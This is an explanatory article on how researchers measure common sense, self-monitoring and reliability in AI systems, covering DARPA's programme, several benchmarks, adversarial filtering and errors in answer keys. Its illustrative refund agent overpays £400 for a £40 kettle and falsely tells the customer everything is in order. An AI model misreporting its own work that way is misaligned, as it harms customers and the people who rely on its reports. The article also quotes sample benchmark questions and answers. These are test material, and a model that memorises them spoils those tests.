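# Measuring common sense, self-monitoring and reliability in AI systems

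## The three goals and the terms used to measure them

Researchers try to measure common sense, self-monitoring and reliability in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that people assume nearly all adults share, and the ability to apply it. Self-monitoring is a system's ability to judge whether its own answer or action is right. Papers often call this metacognition, a word psychologists use for thinking about one's own thinking. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system performs, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average.

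Most of the systems concerned are language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and then write new text in reply to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Their users seem to worry most about reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of over 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. The study counted false statements and the work of checking for them as unreliability.

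### A refund that can go wrong in three ways

In this field, an agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. Suppose a shop puts one in charge of refunds. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy and sends the money back. A customer writes that a £40 kettle never arrived.

The agent might show a lack of common sense by promising a refund once the customer posts the kettle back. The shop's policy requires returns before refunds and doesn't mention parcels that never came, because it's obvious that customers can't return them.

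Or the agent understands the situation and approves the refund, but enters £400 instead of £40 and tells the customer that everything is in order. This is a failure of self-monitoring. The agent had the everyday knowledge it needed but didn't check its own work, and a second look at the amount would have been enough to catch the error.

The agent might also pay the £40 on Monday and refuse an identical request from someone else on Tuesday. This is a failure of reliability, which can also occur when two requests mean the same thing but are worded differently. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of one customer writing "cancel my subscription" and another writing "end my plan". Researchers use the term "perturbation" for a change to the wording or surroundings of a task that should not change the right answer.

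An agent can have one of these properties without the others. An agent that demands the missing kettle back from every customer, every day, is consistent but wrong every time. An agent that makes more mistakes than another, but passes each doubtful case to a human clerk, may well be the better one to use. Rabanser and colleagues take roughly this view when they prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably.

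Papers draw the boundaries between these goals differently. Rabanser and colleagues treat a system's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail as one part of reliability, and call this part predictability. The other three parts are consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, and safety, which means limiting the damage when something fails. They divide the four parts into twelve metrics. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same scheme. There is a good case for scoring self-monitoring separately, though, because an agent that makes the same error on every run would score highly for consistency without ever recognising the error.

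### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. One for the refund agent might hold 100 invented customer messages. The benchmark's makers write an answer key that gives the correct response to each message, such as paying £40 and asking for nothing back. Keys are simplest for multiple-choice questions, where each entry is a letter. Open-ended tasks allow many good answers, so graders, which are often language models themselves, work from a list of criteria. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to compare automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

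Accuracy is the share of tasks on which a system's answer matches the key. If the agent gets 80 of the 100 messages right, its accuracy is 80 percent. That figure describes only those 100 messages, but the shop wants to know how accurate the agent will be on future messages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore used statistical models to estimate accuracy beyond the particular questions in a test, which it calls generalized accuracy, and to measure the uncertainty in that estimate.

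Some of the uncertainty comes from how language models produce text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "approve" has a probability of 90 percent and "decline" 10 percent, about one run in ten will pick "decline" and continue the reply from there. An agent makes many such random choices while processing a single refund. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, warn that the same system can produce very different results when it repeats a task, especially a complex one with several steps.

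Two agents can have the same accuracy but differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose the shop receives ten kinds of refund request. One agent always handles eight kinds correctly and always fails on the other two, while another has an 80 percent chance of handling any request correctly. Over a long test with equal numbers of each kind, both score about 80 percent. The shop can use the first agent and send the two kinds it fails on to a person. That won't work for the second agent, which may fail on any request. Its chance of handling the same request correctly five times in a row is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent.

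Whether a score of 80 percent is good depends partly on what people would score. A human baseline is the score people get on the same benchmark. Burnell and colleagues require that people get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system, including internet search if the system has it. They propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, then reporting the percentage of them that the system outperforms. This ranking suits abilities on which people differ widely. It is less useful for common sense, because human scores hardly vary on questions that nearly every adult answers correctly.

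Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If the 100 refund messages and their answer key had been on a public web page when the developer gathered its text, the model might have scored high only because it had memorised them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions, answers or both private. In its guide, it also tells evaluators to watch for saturation, which is when the leading models all score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them.

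The refund agent consists of a model, instructions, a database connection and a payment tool, so better tools can raise its score even if the model is unchanged. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model for that gain to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being given a calculator. They still favour testing the whole system, because developers often keep its inner workings private and because people will use the whole system.

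### DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme

In October 2018 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, announced a programme to fund research on machine common sense and measure progress towards it. It published a press release, *Teaching Machines Common Sense Reasoning* (2018), and followed it eight days later with a detailed call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018).

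John McCarthy, a founder of the field, suggested in the 1950s that programs might get common sense from formal logic. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018) reviewed later attempts. Cyc, a project to write everyday knowledge down as logical statements, had been running for 35 years and had still not produced a generally useful service. Gunning, who managed the new programme, attributed this mainly to brittleness, because black-and-white symbols never quite fit human concepts. A later system called NELL had extracted facts from the web continuously since January 2010, but the 120 million facts it had accumulated supported little more than looking up answers.

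DARPA took from Wikipedia its definition of common sense as a basic ability to perceive, understand and judge things, which nearly all people share and can be expected to have "without need for debate". It lets a person tell at once whether an elephant will fit through a doorway, or work out who was flying in the sentence "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York". The agency divided the underlying knowledge into intuitive physics (how objects behave), intuitive psychology (what people want and why they act) and the common facts an average adult knows.

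A definition like this does not determine which items belong on a test. Moore, Oakes and colleagues, who built some of the programme's tests, conceded in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that scholars had not agreed on what common sense is. DARPA's working target for general knowledge was the average American adult in 2018, a narrower group than "nearly all people".

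One use DARPA foresaw for machine common sense was a service that would check whether any other AI system's decisions were reasonable, especially in situations its developers had not planned for. Such a service could stop a £400 refund on a £40 kettle without knowing the shop's policy. The proposal links common sense to detecting errors, but using a separate checker is not quite self-monitoring, which requires a system to catch its own mistakes.

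In one of the programme's two branches, teams were to build models with the abilities of an 18-month-old child, and DARPA listed milestones from developmental psychology for them to match. Infants come to expect that an object still exists when something hides it, that it falls if nothing supports it, and that people act in pursuit of goals. Psychologists infer this from how babies look longer at events that break these expectations, a method called violation of expectation. Moore and colleagues adapted the method for AI systems. In one of their tests, an object crosses a room behind two screens with a gap between them. In the possible version it appears in the gap, while in the impossible version it emerges at the far side without having appeared in the gap. The AI system has to indicate how plausible the scene is.

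The team varied the object's path, whether the event was possible, whether there were screens, and whether the system had trained on that object. By comparing the 24 resulting combinations, they could find out what was causing a system's errors. They also showed scenes in which almost nothing happened, to learn how often a system answers "plausible" by default. To keep systems from rehearsing the test, the scene generator they supplied for training produced only possible events and left out some of the test's shapes and movements.

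Teams in the other branch were to build stores of general knowledge and test them on five question sets from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research nonprofit in Seattle. These covered everyday events described in words, everyday events shown in images, the likeliest explanation for a set of observations, the handling of physical objects, and social behaviour. DARPA asked for a test every six months and published targets for each year.

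| Year | Infant milestones to match | Correct answers on each AI2 set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% for prediction | 50% |
| 2 | 50% for prediction, 30% for learning from experience | 60% |
| 3 | 60% for prediction, 50% for learning from experience, 30% for problem solving | 70% |
| 4 | 80% for prediction; for learning from experience, 80% on objects and 50% on agents and places; 50% for problem solving | 80% |

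The targets described the expected pace of progress, and DARPA stressed that it would not use them as pass marks for funding. The early targets were also easier than they look. Two of the AI2 sets, in the form the institute eventually released, offer two answers per question, so guessing gets about 50 percent. Language models later progressed faster than the timetable.

To guard against contamination and repeated guessing, AI2 based the scores that counted on a hidden set of questions and limited how many times each team could try. Researchers could practise on public questions, but they saw only their final mark on the hidden set.

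It was harder to control what the questions measured. MIT Technology Review's *The US military wants to teach AI some basic common sense* printed a sample question in which a student puts one plant near a window and an identical one in a dark room. The reader must choose whether the plant by the window will produce more oxygen, carbon dioxide or water. Many sensible adults have forgotten how photosynthesis works, so a wrong answer may point to a gap in schooling, which DARPA's definition of common sense doesn't cover.

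### Self-monitoring and DeepMind's 2026 framework

Three months later, DARPA announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning, a separate programme for self-monitoring. *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the announcement, called for systems that assess their own performance as conditions change and report it to the people working with them. In its example, a passenger chooses between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One reports that it tells people from objects with 90 percent accuracy in such weather and has done so more than 1,000 times, while the other reports 99 percent accuracy from fewer than 100 attempts. The higher figure would rest on about one observed error, so the passenger needs to know both the accuracy and the number of attempts behind it.

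In 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, judged that self-monitoring still lacked good tests. In March, Burnell and colleagues there published a framework that includes metacognition among ten faculties for judging progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), a post accompanying the paper, lists metacognition among the five abilities with the largest gap in evaluation, along with learning, attention, social cognition and executive functions, which include planning and suppressing habitual responses.

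The framework splits metacognition into knowledge, monitoring and control, and the refund agent needs all three. Knowledge includes recognising its own limits, such as being unable to see the courier's records. Monitoring includes detecting that it has mistakenly typed £400 and accurately estimating how likely its decision is to be right. Control includes correcting the amount. A test that scores only the final refund can't distinguish a system that misses an error from one that detects it but fails to correct it.

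Burnell and colleagues split common sense between two faculties, placing commonsense knowledge under memory and commonsense problem solving under problem solving. This separates knowing a fact from using it. For example, an agent may correctly answer that nobody can return a parcel they never received, yet still demand the return of a kettle that never arrived.

DeepMind ran a contest with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to get the missing tests written. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, explains that the metacognition track was appealing because many everyday complaints about language models, such as that they make unsupported claims or back down at the slightest objection, look like failures of self-monitoring. zxsimon entered that track but won a prize in the one for executive functions.

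Reliability is also missing from DeepMind's list of faculties. Burnell and colleagues treat variation between repeated runs as noise, a source of uncertainty in estimates of a system's ability. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a property of the system and measure it in its own right. An evaluator estimating the refund agent's ability may reasonably average over Monday's payment and Tuesday's refusal, but the variation matters to the customer who wrote on Tuesday and was refused.

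## Choosing or writing questions that test common sense

Questions that test common sense are hard to write. People seldom write down what everyone around them already knows, so there is no textbook to draw on. A question that seems to need everyday knowledge may also be answerable without it, for example because a word in the question tends to appear with the right answer. Much of the work since 2012 has gone into removing these shortcuts.

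### Winograd schemas and the sets that followed

Anyone who has packed a bag can tell that "it" means the trophy in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a test made of such pairs in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had published a similar pair in 1972. Grammar doesn't settle what the pronoun refers to, and counting which words usually occur together doesn't help much, since the two sentences differ by one word and have opposite answers.

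In 2016 the software company Nuance offered $25,000 for a program that could score at least 90 percent. The best entrant scored 58 percent in the qualifying round.

Good schemas are hard to write, and the collection that most researchers used had only 273 questions. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues paid people online to write about 44,000 more for *WinoGrande* (2019). In one, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so ____ had less time to get ready for school. The system fills the blank with one of the two names.

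The five question sets in DARPA's programme included HellaSwag, Physical IQA and Social IQA, which use short scenes instead of the pronoun questions in WinoGrande. WinoGrande came from AI2 but was not one of the five.

HellaSwag, which Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues released in 2019, has about 70,000 questions based on video captions and how-to articles. Each gives the beginning of a scene and four possible endings. In one scene, a woman is outdoors with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath. In the right ending she gets the dog wet and it runs away again, and in one of the wrong endings she climbs into a bathtub with the dog.

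Each question in Physical IQA (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) gives a practical goal and two proposed ways of reaching it. For example, to separate an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle, you could squeeze the bottle, press its mouth against the yolk and release the squeeze, or you could press it against the yolk and keep pushing. Only the first method works, because releasing the squeeze sucks the yolk into the bottle.

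Social IQA (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) tests understanding of people's motives, reactions and likely next actions. In one question, Tracy accidentally presses up against Austin in a small elevator, and it is awkward. The options for why she did it are to get very close to Austin, to squeeze into the elevator and to flirt with him. For some of the wrong options, Sap and colleagues reused answers that people had written to a different question about the same scene, so a system can't rule them out as irrelevant or oddly phrased.

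### Adversarial filtering

Wrong answers are the hard part of writing a multiple-choice test, because the test needs thousands of them and each must be wrong because it defies common sense. HellaSwag's predecessor, SWAG (2018), used a language model to write them. Within about two months, Google's language model BERT scored 86 percent on it, roughly what people scored. Zellers and colleagues then removed the beginning of each scene and gave BERT only the four endings. It still scored 75 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, because it had mostly learned to recognise machine-written prose.

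Their remedy was a stronger version of a procedure called adversarial filtering, which SWAG had already used with weaker models:

1. Take the real beginning and ending of a scene, and have a language model write many other endings.
2. Split the questions at random into two parts. On one part, train a second model, the discriminator, to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. Run the discriminator on the other part. Wherever it easily spots a machine-written ending, swap in a different one.
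4. Split the questions again, train a new discriminator and repeat, until the discriminator does little better than guessing.
5. Have people answer the questions, and drop those where they find a machine-written ending as good as the real one.

Suppose one of the endings for the dog scene uses the word "bucket" three times. A discriminator trained on thousands of machine-written endings will probably detect the repetition, so the procedure replaces that ending with a smoother one. The endings that survive should read like normal prose and be wrong only because events don't unfold that way. Zellers and colleagues used BERT as the discriminator. On the finished set, BERT scored 47 percent and people scored 96 percent.

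WinoGrande's version of the procedure deletes questions instead of rewriting them. One deleted question was about William, who could climb only beginner walls, and Jason, who climbed advanced ones, "because he was very strong". "Strong" appears with "advanced" so often in text that a model can pick Jason without using any knowledge of climbing. About 12,000 of the 44,000 questions remained.

Filtering makes questions hard for one particular model, but that doesn't make them good questions. Facebook's RoBERTa, which was built like BERT but trained for longer on more text, scored 85 percent on HellaSwag in July 2019, two months after the test came out. Bowman and Dahl raised a deeper problem in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). Filtering removes questions that a model answers easily, whether it used a shortcut or had the knowledge being tested,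 so the finished test may leave out large parts of the common sense it was supposed to cover.

### Scoring by probability and scoring a written answer

A language model can take a multiple-choice test without generating text. In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) replaced the pronoun with each candidate answer and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two resulting sentences. If "the trophy is too big" was more probable than "the suitcase is too big", they counted the trophy as the model's answer.

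Comparing endings by probability is harder when they differ in length. An ending's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so every extra word makes it smaller. Suppose a two-word ending has word probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and a four-word ending has 0.6 for every word. The products are 0.20 and about 0.13, so the short ending counts as the model's answer. Evaluators often correct for length by taking the geometric mean per word, which is about 0.45 for the short ending and 0.60 for the long one. With this correction, the same model's answer becomes the long ending.

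The alternative is to let the model write its answer and then grade the text. Most current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a score based only on the probabilities of the options doesn't reflect that work. Evaluators also often can't access a commercial model's probabilities.

Format can complicate the grading of text answers. The developer 3h4x (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, used software to grade and compare two Anthropic models on 30 calls each. Claude Opus 4.8 lost four points because it added reasoning to replies that should have contained only the answer. A lenient grader would have given it 26 out of 30. As 3h4x concedes, a person reading the chat would ignore the extra text, but a program that expects only the answer crashes on it.

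### How language models passed DARPA's 80 percent

DARPA wanted 80 percent on each AI2 set by the programme's fourth year. The table gives percentage scores for the text sets described above. The UNICORN column comes from *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021), in which researchers at AI2 trained one of Google's general-purpose language models on several common-sense sets together.

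| Set | Options | People | Best model at release (2019) | GPT-3 (May 2020) | UNICORN (March 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | 95.6 | 47.3 | 79.3 | 93.9 |
| Physical IQA | 2 | 95 | 77 | 82.8 | 90.1 |
| Social IQA | 3 | 84.4 | 64.5 | not reported | 83.2 |
| WinoGrande (not a DARPA set) | 2 | 94.0 | 79.1 | 77.7 | 86.6 |

UNICORN also scored 87.3 percent on AI2's question set about the most likely explanation for some observations. So by March 2021, less than two and a half years after DARPA's call for proposals, one model had passed the fourth-year target on all four of the programme's text sets. The remaining set used images.

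GPT-3's scores are in some ways more surprising, because RoBERTa and UNICORN had trained on thousands of questions from each set beforehand. OpenAI gave GPT-3 only some worked examples in its prompt, and it still scored above 80 percent on Physical IQA. Contamination may have helped a little. OpenAI flagged 29 percent of the Physical IQA questions as possibly present in the training data, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the rest. In March 2023 its successor, GPT-4, scored 95.3 percent on HellaSwag, level with people.

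The scores settled one old argument by showing that models had learned enough everyday knowledge from ordinary text, without hand-written statements like Cyc's, to choose sensibly between two, three or four options.

They did not produce systems that apply this knowledge reliably. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from the same family as GPT-4, failed every time on a group of questions in a 2026 test. One question in the group asks whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Some questions in the older sets were also faulty, and other researchers have since published repaired versions.

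### SimpleBench and BrainBench

Once the leading models had caught up with people on older question sets, test writers began looking for everyday questions that these models still got wrong. The best known of the resulting tests is SimpleBench, by Philip, who makes the AI Explained videos. In one published sample question, Beth puts several ice cubes into a frying pan each minute while she fries an egg, and the reader must say how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is zero because ice melts in a hot pan, but the numbers in the question can mislead a reader into calculating.

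SimpleBench's questions cover space and time, social intelligence and what its makers call trick questions. There are 213 questions, each with six options, according to a profile of the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average. The prompt asks the model to think step by step, pick the most realistic answer and finish with a letter, which makes the format problem manageable.

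A sample of only nine people averaged 83.7 percent on SimpleBench. When SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* first went online, OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest of 13 models, with 41.7 percent. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4 percent. GPT-4o mini came last on that month's leaderboard with 10.7 percent, well below the 17 percent expected from blind guessing. A model can do worse than guessing only if something draws it to the wrong options, so the traps in the questions misled at least the weaker models as intended.

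The gap closed within a year. In June 2026 Doroshenko, whose newsletter tracks leaderboards, recorded Anthropic's Claude Fable in first place with 81.9 percent. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) shows the leaderboard on 8 September, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5. Both scores are above the human average, and they are the highest on record. The SimpleBench site still had its old title in November.

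*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) is smaller and more systematic. Tang collected reports of everyday questions that models get wrong, including a widely shared one about whether to walk or drive to a car wash, then sorted the errors into 20 categories and wrote five questions for each. The category "implicit physical constraint" includes a question about returning a rental car, which has to be at the agency to be returned. Another category has questions in which a broken device seems to offer the solution, such as whether to google troubleshooting steps or call the provider when your internet connection is down.

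Models answer in their own words, and another language model compares each answer with the key. Tang tested eight models in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 80.3 percent with extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. GPT-4o scored 39.7 percent. Questions about physical constraints and about what someone can see from a given position were the hardest, with an average score of 40 percent. Questions about exponential growth were the easiest, at 95 percent, and Tang suspects that models have seen many classic puzzles of that type.

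Tang's overall ranking of models is probably sound, but the findings for single categories rest on too few answers to be reliable. Tang reports that extended thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 20 points on questions that depend on the scope of a word, and calls this overthinking. The paper describes ten runs per question, but it reports 300 answers per model for 100 questions, which is three runs each. A category of five questions therefore has 15 answers, and a 20-point drop amounts to three fewer correct answers.

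### Humanity's Sixth Sense

In October 2026 the data company Scale AI and its partner Elorian released a test of everyday judgement about pictures and silent video clips. Its 522 tasks include judging whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars and working out why someone in a clip stops running after a bus. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) reports that people scored 93.1 percent and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since taken first place on Scale Labs' leaderboard with 55.4 percent. Both models' scores have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the gap between them is too small to rank them reliably.

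Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and a task survived only if three further reviewers approved it, one after another. The reviewers dropped questions that needed specialist knowledge, questions that a close-up of the relevant part of the picture would answer, and questions on which people disagreed. Only 15 percent of the tasks were left. This procedure resembles adversarial filtering with people in place of the discriminator, and it has a similar side effect. The human score is high partly because the reviewers kept only questions on which people agree.

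A model writes its own answer instead of choosing from options, and Claude Opus 5 checks that the answer meets every criterion on a short list. Judges from two other companies reached the same verdict on more than 95 percent of answers. When Guo and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra without the pictures, its score fell to 6.6 percent. This is a large improvement on the design of SWAG, where BERT scored 75 percent with the scene removed.

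Guo and colleagues analyzed 8,573 wrong answers and attributed 53 percent of them to perception, meaning that the model misjudged something visible, such as an object's size or the direction someone was facing. Another 41 percent involved information not directly in the picture, such as a motive, an earlier event or the number of objects behind an obstacle. Only 5 percent came from faulty reasoning about correctly understood facts.

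These figures make it doubtful that the test mainly measures common sense. The largest cause of error, at 21 percent, is overlooking a decisive visual cue, which the paper classifies under information not directly in the picture. If these cases are counted as perception errors instead, about three-quarters of the errors involve something visible in the picture. A model that mistakes a van for a smaller car may still have the knowledge that large vehicles don't fit into small gaps.

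An experiment with tools supports the same conclusion. On 388 of the tasks, some of the models worked as agents that could inspect the images more closely. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8 to 51.3 percent, and GPT-6 Astra's reached 59.3 percent. The models overlooked fewer cues and misidentified fewer objects. But zooming in on a flat image doesn't restore its depth, and the models still mistook objects that overlap in the picture for objects that line up in space, 102 times without the tools and 101 times with them.

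Of the 25 models, 21 scored lowest on social questions. The answer key is also least reliable for these questions, because it records what annotators inferred about strangers from their looks and behaviour. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators were a demographically narrow group, and treat these scores as a measure of agreement with the annotators.

### Multiple choice or free answers, public or private questions

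Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, and it is clear which answer the model chose. But a model can guess or work by elimination, and SimpleBench's six options reduce this problem without removing it. Free answers are closer to what a user would see, but they need a judge, which can make mistakes. In either format, evaluators can check for shortcuts as Zellers and Guo did, by removing the part of the question that should matter and measuring how far the score falls.

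Publishing the questions lets anyone inspect them and report errors, but it also makes them more likely to end up in models' training data (contamination). When OpenAI tested GPT-3, it flagged 45 percent of the original Winograd questions as possibly contaminated. Philip at first kept all of the SimpleBench questions private, but later published a sample.

Testing a company's model on a private question reveals the question to the company. Scale Labs therefore lists a model only if its developer is encountering the prompts for the first time. Humanity's Sixth Sense has a public dataset page, and its pictures come from open collections such as Wikimedia Commons. Its questions were new in October 2026, so contamination is least likely to have raised the early scores.

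### The dispute over trick questions

HellaSwag uses ordinary scenes, while SimpleBench and BrainBench consist largely of situations in which the obvious answer is wrong. Test writers made this change because ordinary questions no longer separate the best models. The change also affects what a score means. Tang chose categories in which models were already known to fail, so a model that scores 80 percent on BrainBench doesn't necessarily get one in five everyday questions wrong.

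Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a newer set of 544 text and image prompts that goes back to plainer requests. In the published example, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The task is routine and has no trap, but it tests visual perception and care more than everyday knowledge. Google is also inviting the public to send in everyday questions that models still get wrong, so here too the models' failures will influence what goes into the test.

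The main objection to trick questions is that they test attention to wording. Erickson and Mattson showed in 1981 that most people, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Human scores on benchmarks also give the objection some support. People get about 95 percent on HellaSwag and Physical IQA but only 84 percent on SimpleBench. If adults miss one question in six, the test must be measuring something besides the common sense that nearly all adults share.

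Tang replies that BrainBench's questions are not tricks in this sense, because any adult can answer them within seconds. Nobody has to be on their guard to realise that a rental car must go back to the agency. Tang says the models have the knowledge but follow a pattern in their training text that links short distances with walking. This is plausible and fits DeepMind's distinction between knowing a fact and using it. But Tang didn't test any people, so the claim that adults find the questions trivial is an assumption.

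Tang also translated the questions into Chinese. The average score fell only from 66.6 to 64.0 percent, and Tang concludes that the English phrasing did not cause the errors. But the translation kept every trap, so a model that overlooks details of wording could make the same mistakes in both languages.

A stronger reply is that real requests contain unintentional traps. The customer whose kettle never arrived gives the refund agent a problem much like a BrainBench question, in which one detail makes a familiar rule useless. If the agent misses that detail, the customer doesn't get the money back and hardly cares whether the cause was poor attention or poor common sense.

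Test writers could follow the example of Winograd's pairs and match each trick question with a similar one that has no trick. In the rental agency example, the second question could be about someone who only wants to ask about opening hours and should therefore walk across the street. A model that understands the situation will answer both questions correctly, while one that has only learned to expect a catch will say to drive in the second case too. BrainBench contains only trick questions, and SimpleBench's standard prompt includes a hint to pick the most realistic answer, so some of the rise in scores on such tests may come from models learning to expect a catch.

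## Checking the answer key and the human baseline

When an entry in an answer key is wrong, a system loses a point for answering correctly. If five entries in the key to the 100 refund messages are wrong, an agent that makes no errors will score 95 percent. An agent that scores 97 percent must have made at least two errors, because only 95 entries are correct, and it may well have seen the key in training. An agent that answers 95 messages correctly will score about 90 percent, and roughly half of its apparent errors will be errors in the key.

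These errors affect human baselines too, because people take the same test. The baselines also depend on who took the test, how many people did and exactly what they had to do.

### Collecting independent judgements

To test an answer key, evaluators hide it, have several people answer each item separately, and compare their answers with one another and with the key. The percentage of matching answers can mislead because some matches happen by chance. If two clerks each approve 80 percent of refund requests at random, they will agree on about 68 percent of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) without reading any. Researchers often report kappa instead, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If the clerks still approve 80 percent each but agree on 90 percent of requests, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark for self-monitoring,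 reports a kappa of 0.851 for five people working blind, who agreed unanimously on 85.5 percent of 600 items.

The remedy for a disputed item depends on the cause. Bowman and Dahl distinguish careless labels, unclear questions and legitimate disagreement, such as over whether someone who ate a burrito ate a sandwich. Evaluators can correct a careless label and rewrite an unclear question. When the disagreement is legitimate, they can drop the item or give partial credit, so that an answer chosen by three out of five people earns 0.6 of a point.

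If they do neither, a model can appear superhuman without having better judgement than anyone. Bowman and Dahl explain that a model trained on a benchmark's examples can learn which answer annotators usually give. The people who set the human baseline give their own opinions and lose points whenever they are in the minority.

### Disputed items in the older benchmarks

Two studies from 2024 measured how many items in the older common-sense sets were in dispute. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, by Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, examined 125 questions from Social IQA and 125 from CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. People saw one option at a time and rated it from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"), for a total of 5,000 ratings. On 22.4 percent of the questions, the option with the highest average rating differed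 from the answer in the key. One question asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is wrong according to the key.

When people saw all the options together and picked the best, the majority agreed with the key on more than 87 percent of questions, so the 22.4 percent figure doesn't mean that 22.4 percent of the keys are wrong. The disputed questions still affect scores a good deal. GPT-4 matched the Social IQA key on 89.9 percent of the undisputed questions and 53.8 percent of the disputed ones, while the human majority matched it on 94.4 and 71.2 percent. Some of this drop follows from the definition, since Palta and colleagues counted a question as disputed when the ratings contradicted the key. But they read the disputed questions and found that most were ambiguous or had options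 that didn't fit.

Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) studied simpler material in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*. Their 2,000 sentences came from the ComVE benchmark and were either plausible ("He drinks milk") or implausible ("He drinks apple"). Five online workers judged each sentence. The team then tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each level of agreement among the workers and scored it against both the workers' majority and the published key.

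| Workers' votes | Sentences | ChatGPT, scored by the majority | ChatGPT, scored by the published key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1,249 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 to 1 | 497 | 90% | 86% |
| 3 to 2 | 254 | 70% | 76% |

ChatGPT's overall score, weighted by the number of sentences in each group, is between 90 and 91 percent with either key. Dropping the 254 most disputed sentences raises it by two or three points. In this case, dropping disputed sentences changes the score more than switching keys does.

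Part of the disagreement probably arose because the workers judged each sentence alone, which is harder than the ComVE task of choosing the more plausible of two similar sentences. Kejriwal and colleagues also found that people differed much more over particular sentences than in how many sentences they called plausible overall. Removing overly strict or lenient workers would therefore not have helped much, so evaluators have to find the disputed sentences instead.

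The human score also varies with the procedure. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people answer 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks for *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, and the answers matched the keys only 69.7 percent of the time. On Social IQA they matched 68 percent of the time, compared with the 84.4 percent reported by the benchmark's makers and 89.1 percent for the majority vote collected by Palta and colleagues. A majority vote cancels out individual slips, whereas Ying and colleagues counted individual answers and had people move a slider for every option. The UNICORN model's 83.2 percent is therefore 15 points above the human score, about level with it or 6 points below it, depending on the baseline.

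Ying and colleagues want benchmarks to keep disputed items and compare the spread of a system's answers with the spread of people's. If 60 percent of people say that Ash feels proud and 40 percent say relieved, a model that always answers "proud" leaves out the second group's answer. This approach makes sense for a system that has to anticipate how different people will react, and Ying and colleagues recommend it only for tests of human-like thinking. But a refund agent has to make one decision per customer. If experienced clerks disagree about a message, the shop's policy is probably unclear, and the shop should clarify it before testing an agent on it.

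### Measuring common sense without an answer key

Most benchmarks are based on the assumption that people share one common sense, which an answer key can record. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) dropped this assumption in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (PNAS Nexus). They used 2,046 people's ratings of 4,407 short statements. Nearly all of the raters were in the United States, and an earlier project had recruited them through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read 50 random statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most others would. Each statement received about 23 ratings.

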